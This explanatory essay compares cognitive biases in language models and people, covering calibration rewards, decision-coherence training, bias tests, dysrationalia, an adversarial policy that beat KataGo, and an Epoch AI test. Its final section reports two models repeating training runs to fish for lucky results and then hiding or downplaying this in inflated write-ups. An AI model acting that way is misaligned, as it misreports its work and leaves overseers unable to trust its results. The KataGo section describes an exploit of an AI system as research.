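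Part of the problem came from the conversation format. The fine-tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the transcript as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model was therefore improved calibration without retraining.

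These models had been through several kinds of fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from human ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models often favoured confident answers whether or not they were right. Rewards that don't depend on human ratings can also encourage overconfidence. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a confident guess never scores lower than "I don't know". Most benchmarks score answers this way, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several reward schemes on small models and found that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence.

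A different reward can largely correct this. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence of q. The Brier penalty is the squared error of q, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Its expected value is:

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The expected penalty is smallest when a model's stated confidence matches its actual chance of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.40 if it always claims certainty and 0.24 if it always states 60% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) added this penalty to the usual reward for correctness. Calibration improved substantially with little or no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question not in the training data.

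The evidence on fine-tuning without rewards is mixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training a model to imitate example answers kept it well calibrated. But in *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the same kind of training often raised a model's confidence in answers that were getting worse.

Overconfidence mostly appears after pretraining and depends on what the later training rewards, whereas the biases in the swapping experiment followed the pretrained model from one fine-tuning dataset to the other. To remove a bias, a developer therefore has to find out where that particular bias comes from.

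### Training a model to decide coherently

Removing biases one at a time is slow, and Song and colleagues warn that a bias reduced in one context often returns in another. An alternative is to teach a model the general rule that its decisions should follow. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using simple decisions in which the model either acts or holds back.

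In one of their cases, a university must decide whether to offer extra support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, c_FP the cost of acting needlessly and c_FN the cost of wrongly holding back, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p·c_FN. The two are equal at the threshold:

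$$p^{*}=\frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}}+c_{\text{FN}}}$$

Here the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. A model that estimates the risk at 20% should offer support, because the expected loss is 80 with support and 200 without it.

The team built 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure. They first asked each model for the probability of the event, without mentioning a decision. Then, in a new conversation, they gave it the same facts along with the costs, and asked for a probability and a decision. They used five pairs of costs and eight framings of the same choice, such as an insurance purchase, a bet or a trade.

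The six models were small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and of Qwen3.5, with about 2 to 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just stated. Mentioning the costs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would, even though the costs were not evidence about the event. Step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8% in three of the larger models, but the smaller ones still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of cases.

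Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to repeat the probability they had given before seeing the costs and to choose the action that probability implied. They trained some versions to answer immediately and others to write out the calculation. They left five of the datasets and some of the framings out of training to test what the models had learned.

Both versions improved, but unevenly. The models that answered at once applied the decision rule well to new subjects. Five of the six had error rates within 3 percentage points of those on familiar subjects, and the sixth did better on the new ones. They had more trouble with new framings, and when training had left out every framing of a similar kind, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Writing out the calculation brought errors below 2% for three models on familiar framings. On unfamiliar kinds of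 framing, however, three of the trained models did worse than they had before training, when they were only told to reason step by step.

The stability of the probabilities showed the reverse pattern. New framings hardly affected it, but new subjects made the remaining shifts two to three times larger. The models had therefore done more than memorise answers, but they had not learned a rule they could apply to any subject and wording.

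Another experiment replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about how long an intervention takes. Without both costs, there is no threshold to compare the probability with, so no decision is justified. Untrained models that answered immediately correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. But models trained both to check for missing costs and to decide made more mistakes when no cost was missing, and using a separate model for each task usually gave the best results.

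This training makes a model's decisions agree with its beliefs but doesn't make those beliefs more accurate, because the training target is the model's own earlier estimate. If a model puts a student's risk of dropping out at 5% when it is really 60%, a perfectly trained version will consistently refuse support. The Brier penalty addresses inaccurate beliefs by comparing the model's estimates with actual outcomes.

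## How current models compare with people

Researchers compare language models' biases with people's by testing the models with experiments that psychologists designed for people. The results vary with the model, the bias and the wording of the question. Some models do much better than people on some tests and much worse on others.

### Scoring a bias

Researchers can measure a bias as Itzhak and colleagues did, by comparing a model's answers to a treatment version of a problem, which contains an irrelevant feature, with its answers to a control version, which doesn't. The model answers each version many times in separate conversations. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used this score:

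$$s=k\cdot\frac{\mu_T-\mu_C}{n-1}$$

The model picks one of n numbered options on a scale. Its average choice is μ_C in the control version and μ_T in the treatment version. The factor k is set to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means a shift in the usual human direction. Suppose a question has 11 options, and a high anchor raises the average choice from option 5 to option 7. People also move towards anchors, so k is 1 and the score is 2/10, or 0.2. If the anchor instead lowered the average to option 3, the score would be −0.2.

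Positive and negative scores can cancel out across several problems, which would make an erratic model look unbiased. Using the absolute value of the score, |s|, avoids this.

A positive score shows that a model errs in the same direction as people, but not whether it errs more than they do. Measuring that requires a human baseline, which is the result when people answer the same questions. Many studies have no baseline, or use one from an older experiment with different wording.

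### What the tests can get wrong

Famous experiments appear in many textbooks along with the right answers, so a model may give the right answer without having learnt the rule behind it. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. In one problem, the model must choose whether it is more probable that a person has a certain job, or that she has that job and also belongs to an activist group. The combination can't be more probable, because everyone who fits it also has the job. People often choose it anyway, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Jev answered the original problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times. Across 30 further versions, it was wrong 54% of the time.

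Naming a well-known experiment in the prompt can also produce a bias. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. About a third of human subjects go along with the group. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it went along 83% of the time when the prompt called the task a replication of the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. The model may have been acting out the expected result or treating the name as an instruction. Naming the experiment had little effect on two Llama models.

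Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers as much as the bias being tested. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements no longer stood.

A good test therefore needs ordinary paraphrases for comparison. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models rewritten versions of the same facts. Rewriting a scenario to emphasise different values reversed 36% to 47% of decisions on average, while ordinary paraphrases reversed 18% to 22%. More vivid wording reversed 9% to 17%, no more than paraphrasing did, so its effect would have looked like a framing bias without that comparison.

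Some tests also lack a clear right answer. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B about invented quantities, its estimates moved almost all the way to the anchor, about twice as far as people's usually do. But the anchor was the only number available, so using it may have been sensible.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, raise a broader objection, using the example of a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one. Treating a preference for inaction as a bias assumes a moral view about what the car should do. This is a good objection to tests that score a contested choice as an error, but it is much weaker when a model gives opposite advice on the same choice because someone reworded the question.

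### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic psychological problems and found several human-like errors, including a framing effect. Hagendorff and colleagues reported that year that intuitive errors on trick questions appeared as models grew larger, then mostly disappeared in later chat models. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise both studies in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026).

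The improvement was uneven. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) reported that ChatGPT committed the conjunction fallacy in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 10 of 20 for people.

Reasoning models seemed likely to do better, because psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thought that slower deliberation can correct. Kraishan tested this idea with 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability (judging events more likely when examples come easily to mind), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing project because one has already invested in it).

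The seven models came from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, and compared GPT-5.1 with its reasoning on and off. The reasoning models had reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The study ran each combination ten times, making 12,350 calls to the models in total.

The limits did not control the amount of reasoning very well. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lower limits. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually used.

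More reasoning brought no reliable benefit. The average |s| was 0.031 higher for reasoning models than for their counterparts, which could be chance. In no model did |s| reliably fall as reasoning increased. Telling the models to restate every number in the question lowered anchoring slightly on all five anchoring problems, but five problems were too few to rule out chance.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
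|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as people, but framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation in the opposite direction. Only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable after Kraishan allowed for the small number of problems and for testing six biases at once.

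The study used five problems per bias, so one or two unusual scenarios could change a score a lot. It had no human subjects of its own and included none of the strongest models of late 2026, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 reasoning tokens on any problem. The reversals also conflict with earlier results from Malberg and colleagues, who built the collection of scenarios and used it to find biases in the human direction. Kraishan could not establish why the results differed.

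### Why a reversed bias is still an error

The two versions of a problem contain the same relevant information, so they have the same best answer. Suppose the evidence supports option 6 on an 11-point scale, but one wording leads a person to choose option 9 and a model to choose option 3. The model's bias is in the opposite direction from the person's, but both answers are three points from the best one.

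This argument works only if the feature that varies is irrelevant. Kraishan points out that an agent that maximised its average payoff would also get a negative score on the loss-aversion problems. The loss-aversion reversal, the largest in the table, may therefore not be an error, but the framing reversal is harder to justify.

### Where models do better than people

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements violated the rules of probability, compared with 58.5% of people's. GPT-5's judgements were therefore much more coherent than people's, but coherent beliefs can still be inaccurate, as the equal-sequence agent's were.

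Models also handle sunk costs well. In people, past spending raises willingness to continue a poor project by about 35 percentage points, according to the baseline Bose used. It had practically no effect on gpt-oss-120B, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and whether the project came from a textbook or was invented. The scenarios stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which may have made the right answer easy to find. In all 2,000 of its sunk-cost trials, Jev refused to invest.

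Irrelevant numbers also affected Jev much less than legal professionals in an earlier experiment. When the total of two dice rose from 3 to 9, the professionals' average sentence for a shoplifter rose by about 2.5 months, while Jev's rose by 0.3 months. However, Jev had to choose within a range of 3 to 9 months, and Imperatrice and colleagues calculated its sentence from the probabilities it gave each option, so the exact ratio between the two increases means little.

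In the most direct comparison, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles. They measured how closely each set of choices correlated with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 would mean that the choices rose and fell together perfectly.

| Who chose | Correlation with the payoff maximiser |
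|---|---|
| Leading reasoning models | 0.86 to 1 |
| Leading models without reasoning training | below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

The reasoning models in this group, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave nearly the same answers whichever option came first. This is a more convincing sign of rationality than payoff maximisation, because no sensible goal depends on the order of the options. A person who prefers a certain $60 to a 70% chance of $100 gives up $10 on average, but she may reasonably dislike risk. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues think their choice of gambles emphasised the ways people depart from payoff maximisation.

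People were much less sensitive to the order of the options than the models without reasoning training. When they saw a list of past outcomes instead of stated probabilities, people became more like the payoff maximiser, whereas every leading model became less like it. The models' shift was small in most of the reasoning models and large in the others.

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 appear in both this study and Kraishan's, so the models alone can't explain why reasoning seems to help so much in one and not at all in the other. The most likely explanation is that arithmetic can settle gambles with stated payoffs, while management scenarios require judgement about what is relevant. Even for anchoring, the evidence on reasoning is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites two studies in which reasoning models anchored less than other models, and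 one in which stronger GPT models anchored despite instructions to ignore the number.

### Framing in models that answer directly

Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models in November 2026 with scenarios based on a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In the original human experiment, 72% of people chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22% did when the same option was described as 400 people dying.

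| Model | Chose the safe option, gain wording | Chose the safe option, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

Four of the six gaps were larger than in the original human experiment. The two programmes save the same number of people on average, so an agent that cared only about that number would lose nothing by switching between them. If one programme saved slightly more people, the same switching would mean saving fewer people on average than always choosing the better one.

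The models could also read up to four cards with further details. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's rose to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. Among 198 students, the gap was 19 points in decisions made after reading at most one card. However, each topic had the same wording for all the students, so differences between topics may have contributed to the gap.

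These gaps are in the same direction as people's, whereas Kraishan found the reverse. Both studies included a Qwen3 model that answers directly, so differences in the scenarios and the form of the answers probably explain more of the disagreement than the choice of models. "Framing effect" covers several kinds of test, and a model's result on one poorly predicts its result on another.

Ge and colleagues found that models without reasoning training were more sensitive to gains and losses than people were. But their measure counts an agent as consistent if it picks one gamble when the amounts are gains and the other when they are losses. Someone who takes a sure gain but gambles to avoid a sure loss, the classic human pattern, would count as perfectly consistent. This may partly explain why people scored so well.

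### Moral choices

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) began by comparing language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Some biases were stronger in the models than in people, including omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, in moral dilemmas. The models were also more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good.

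A second study with 474 people found the omission bias again. Most of the models also had a bias toward answering "no", which people did not share, so the models' advice depended on how the question was worded. A model might say "no" when asked whether to report a colleague and "no" when asked whether to keep quiet. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared with everyday dilemmas.

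Omission bias is an error only on some moral views, since many people believe causing harm is worse than allowing it. The bias towards "no" is an error on any moral view, because the two answers contradict each other. Dentella and colleagues mention another bias found only in models, a tendency to answer "yes" in a different kind of test.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that models generally exaggerate human biases and that many of these biases grow with each generation of models. Most of its evidence concerns prejudice about race, gender and other social categories. For errors of reasoning, it cites studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4o and the work on moral dilemmas. The results for GPT-5 on probability and for reasoning models on gambles don't fit such a general claim.

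### Newer models at work

Most bias tests give a model all the information at once, but many models now search for information themselves. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models that search, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much newer than the models in Kraishan's study. Each model searched a small collection of documents for facts about invented people and events, and some of the documents supported a wrong answer.

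In one experiment, the first page of search results always contained the same three documents, with either the misleading one or the correct one listed first. Putting the misleading document first made Opus 5 choose the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order had no detectable effect on either model.

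When the misleading document came first, the two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 5 usually didn't open a correct document, but in the 58 runs where it did, it never chose the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened a correct document but still chose the wrong answer in 69% of those runs.

The models differed even more when a user suggested a wrong answer and asked them to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mostly because it found less of the evidence against the suggested answer. Opus 5's accuracy did not fall.

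Xiao and Yu also gave the models a record of ten unsuccessful search steps. Opus 5 was 15 points less likely to change its approach after this record than after an equally long record of irrelevant searches, and GPT-5.6 Sol was 5 points less likely. The models may have been continuing the pattern in the record rather than showing a sunk-cost effect, because the difference was no smaller when the record described the work as someone else's. No people did these tasks, so the results can't show whether either model searches better or worse than a person.

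Choices alone can also hide a bias. In the original framing problem, changing the wording from gains to losses only reduced the share of Jev's answers favouring the certain option from 100% to 97%. But the probability Jev gave to the risky option rose by 34 points. In an edited problem, the same change lowered that probability by about 11 points. A program that acts only when Jev's probability is above 80% could behave differently even though Jev's preferred answer stayed the same.

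On the edited conjunction problem, Jev gave the wrong answer a probability of about 97%, even though its developer trains it to give probabilities that match outcomes. All 500 runs used the same problem, so this is one very confident mistake and can't establish how well calibrated Jev is in general. The test had no human comparison group.

The table includes only results with some human reference point. Kraishan's scores use the usual direction of human error, not a measured human result.

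| Compared with people | Bias | Models | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Breaking the rules of probability | GPT-5: 18.8% of judgements | 58.5% | *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* |
| Weaker | Sunk cost in written scenarios | gpt-oss-120B: practically none | About 35 points | Bose |
| Weaker | Conformity, experiment not named | gpt-oss-120B: 0% | About 37% | Bose |
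| Weaker | Anchoring on dice when sentencing | Jev: 0.3 months | 2.5 months | Imperatrice and colleagues |
| Stronger | Framing, answering directly | Four of six models: 60 to 79 points | 50 points in the original experiment | Chandramouli and Gernand |
| Stronger | Omission bias in moral dilemmas | Usually favour inaction | Weaker preference for inaction | Cheung and colleagues |
| Reversed | Framing in management scenarios | Seven models: average score −0.34 | Positive direction | Kraishan |
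| Possibly reversed | Loss aversion, confirmation bias, escalation | Seven models: average scores −0.59 to −0.07 | Positive direction | Kraishan |
| Only in models | Answering "no" however the question is worded | Most models tested | Not found | Cheung and colleagues |

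## High ability beside poor judgement in people and machines

Strong language models still make systematic errors, and so do very intelligent people. Psychologists have studied these errors in people for much longer, and they disagree about how far someone's judgement can fall short of their intelligence.

### Dysrationalia

Psychologists have traditionally diagnosed dyslexia when a child reads much worse than their score on an intelligence test suggests. In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) applied the same idea to judgement. He proposed a new learning disability, which he called dysrationalia, for people who fail to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence.

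Dysrationalia is possible because intelligence tests don't measure everything that matters in thinking. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) argue that the tests leave out parts of thinking itself, whereas critics usually complain about missing emotional or social skills, as if the tests at least covered thinking. A typical test has questions on vocabulary, numbers and patterns. None of them shows whether people choose sensibly given their goals or weigh evidence fairly when it contradicts their opinions.

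### Why people don't use an ability they have

Stanovich's explanation relies on a common distinction between Type 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and Type 2 thinking, which is slow and takes effort. People are "cognitive misers" who avoid the effort when they can, and their first answer is usually good enough. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich holds that people need three things to avoid an error when it isn't. They have to notice that the first answer may be wrong (detection), hold it back while they work out a better one (override), and have learned tools of reasoning such as the rules of probability (mindware).

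A well-known puzzle shows how people can go wrong when they don't notice that their first answer needs checking. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. Many students at Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got this wrong, though they could have done the arithmetic.

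In another puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Many people reply that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. According to Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, most people can work through both possibilities when it's clear that they need to, such as when "cannot be determined" isn't an option. Most don't do so unprompted, and whether they do is only weakly related to intelligence.

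Missing mindware causes a different kind of error. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a virus, and that a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. When people are asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the virus, they most often say 95%. The right answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test will be positive for one who has the virus and about 50 who don't. Someone who has never learnt to consider the background rate could think hard about this question and still get it wrong.

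People taking an intelligence test are told to concentrate and can see that every question needs thought. The test therefore measures how well they reason when they know they should, which may predict poorly how often they reason carefully without being told. For this reason, Stanovich's *On the distinction between rationality and intelligence* (2012) gives intelligence and rationality different places in its model of the mind.

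Abler people may also have better first answers, so they have less to override. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that statistics interfered with abler people's attempts to judge by stereotype, which suggests that probabilities came to mind more readily than stereotypes. Less able people showed the reverse pattern. Practice may have made statistical thinking automatic for the abler group. The finding complicates Stanovich's account of how intelligence helps, but it doesn't explain why so many intelligent people fail the puzzle about Anne.

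### Which biases intelligence protects against

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies, which found no correlation between cognitive ability and many of the best-known biases, including anchoring, framing effects, the sunk-cost effect and omission bias.

In a further experiment, more able people were better at avoiding some other errors. One was denominator neglect, such as preferring a lottery with 8 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10 because 8 is more than 1. Another was probability matching, which means guessing each outcome as often as it occurs. If a light is red 70% of the time and green otherwise, someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

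Stanovich and West report that scores on problems of probability and scientific reasoning have correlations with intelligence of roughly 0.20 to 0.35. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so intelligence accounts for only 4% to 12% of the variation in these scores.

Someone who sees both wordings of a framing problem may realise that they describe the same choice. If each person sees only one wording, they have no cue that the wording matters, and researchers have to compare the size of the effect in high and low scorers on tests of cognitive ability. Stanovich and West say that many classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in experiments of this kind. We would expect this if intelligent people are good at correcting a bias they have noticed but no better than others at noticing it.

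The clearest case is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they favour one's own side. In one experiment, subjects read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other subjects read the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was similar when subjects were asked whether the car should be allowed on the streets like any other, which suggests that reluctance to tell another country what to do does not fully explain it. Subjects of above-average intelligence showed no less bias, either here or on any of 15 other issues that the same researchers examined, such as whether smokers admit that second-hand smoke is harmful.

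Intelligence does help when the instructions tell people to set their beliefs aside. For example, people may be told to assume that everything smoked is healthy, and then have to decide whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy. More intelligent people are better at recognising that it does.

Most of these subjects were university students, whose intelligence varies less than that of the general population. This narrower range tends to lower correlations, but it is probably not the only reason some were practically zero.

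### The evidence that the two are closely related

Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later developed a broad test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. Its 20 parts cover subjects such as scientific reasoning, probability, financial literacy and beliefs that impair thinking, according to the Templeton Foundation, which helped to fund the work. Scores on the test correlated at 0.695 with scores on a short test of verbal ability. Verbal ability therefore accounted statistically for about 48% of the variation in rational thinking scores, far more than Stanovich and West had reported for single problems.

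Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality to 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had never attended college. They used the results to estimate latent variables, which represent what several tests have in common and leave out most of the random error in each. The correlation between general intelligence and rationality was 0.54.

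Random error makes ordinary correlations too low. If two tests have an observed correlation of r, and their reliabilities (the shares of the differences in scores that are not random error) are a and b, the correlation without that error is:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{a\,b}}$$

In Burgoyne and colleagues' data, a test of whether people ignore background proportions correlated 0.33 with a standard test of visual patterns. Correcting for the tests' reliabilities, 0.46 and 0.81, raises the correlation to 0.33/√(0.46 × 0.81), or about 0.54. Unreliable tests can therefore make a fairly strong correlation look weak. Stanovich and West reply that even corrected figures leave room for large discrepancies between ability and judgement.

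Burgoyne and colleagues agree that rationality and intelligence are distinct. Scores on their rationality tests still had something in common after they controlled for general intelligence. But they dropped one of the four tests because people who did well on the other tests did worse on it. Of the remaining three, a test of the conjunction fallacy contributed by far the most to what the scores had in common. The result is therefore mainly about skill with probabilities and provides little evidence about myside bias.

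A larger study, described in Dolan (2025), *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, came to a stronger conclusion. The psychologist Timothy Bates analysed results from 1,570 people, including identical and fraternal twins, and measured rationality with a few puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Bates, who called the puzzles "a great little IQ test", found that the same general ability explained performance on them and on ordinary intelligence tests. Adding a separate factor for rationality explained nothing more.

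This is a serious problem for anyone who uses those puzzles as evidence of a separate ability, as Stanovich and West do. It is less of a problem for their wider claim, because each puzzle is an arithmetic question with one right answer, and people are given it in a test, where they expect to have to think.

We can calculate how much difference these correlations make. Suppose intelligence and rationality both follow a bell curve with a correlation of r. People with an IQ of 130 are two standard deviations above average in intelligence. On average they will be 2r standard deviations above average in rationality, with a spread of √(1 − r²) around that level. The share of them who are less rational than the average person is then:

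| Correlation | Source of the figure | Share below average in rationality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Single reasoning problems, lowest | 34% |
| 0.35 | Single reasoning problems, highest | 23% |
| 0.54 | Burgoyne and colleagues | 10% |
| 0.695 | The 20-part rationality test | 3% |

Even with the highest correlation, about one very intelligent person in forty would score below average, though random error in the tests would account for some of those results. Both sides can therefore accept that dysrationalia exists, but they disagree about how common it is. The answer depends largely on whether we judge people by what they do when a problem clearly calls for careful thought or by what they do unprompted. Unprompted judgement is closer to everyday life, where people aren't told which problems need careful thought. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite evidence that people with poor decision-making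 scores have more bad outcomes in life, even after allowing for their reasoning ability. Such scores predict bankruptcy, among other outcomes.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program released in 2019, learnt the game by playing against itself. Before each move it examines possible continuations, and with enough search it plays far better than any human.

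In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacking program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team blocked this trick with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a second attacker with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

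The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

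The attacker was so weak at Go that amateurs could beat it. A Go expert on the team learnt the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Others have since used the same trick against several other leading Go programs.

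In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version examining 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games against it examining 100,000. The attacker still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

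The developers had therefore trained KataGo to resist one form of the trick without removing the underlying weakness. But the new attack took more computing power for each gain in its win rate, and Wang and colleagues thought that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing power to be practical. These 2023 results don't show how well current Go programs would resist such attacks.

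### Two models that overstated their research

KataGo can only play Go, so it can't show whether a system with wide abilities might also judge badly. Leading language models have much wider abilities, and some have proved famous mathematical conjectures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two of these models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a way of improving a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

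Epoch AI compared the methods invented by GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure was 15% after allowing for that and for extra runs that should not have counted. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

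Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a method has no effect but its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, so the method will look like an improvement. Their reasoning records show that both models knew this and repeated the runs anyway. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

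Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a method based on a partial reconstruction of the human one, but fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 began to reconstruct the human method but stopped after several experiments failed. Owen and Bye add that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

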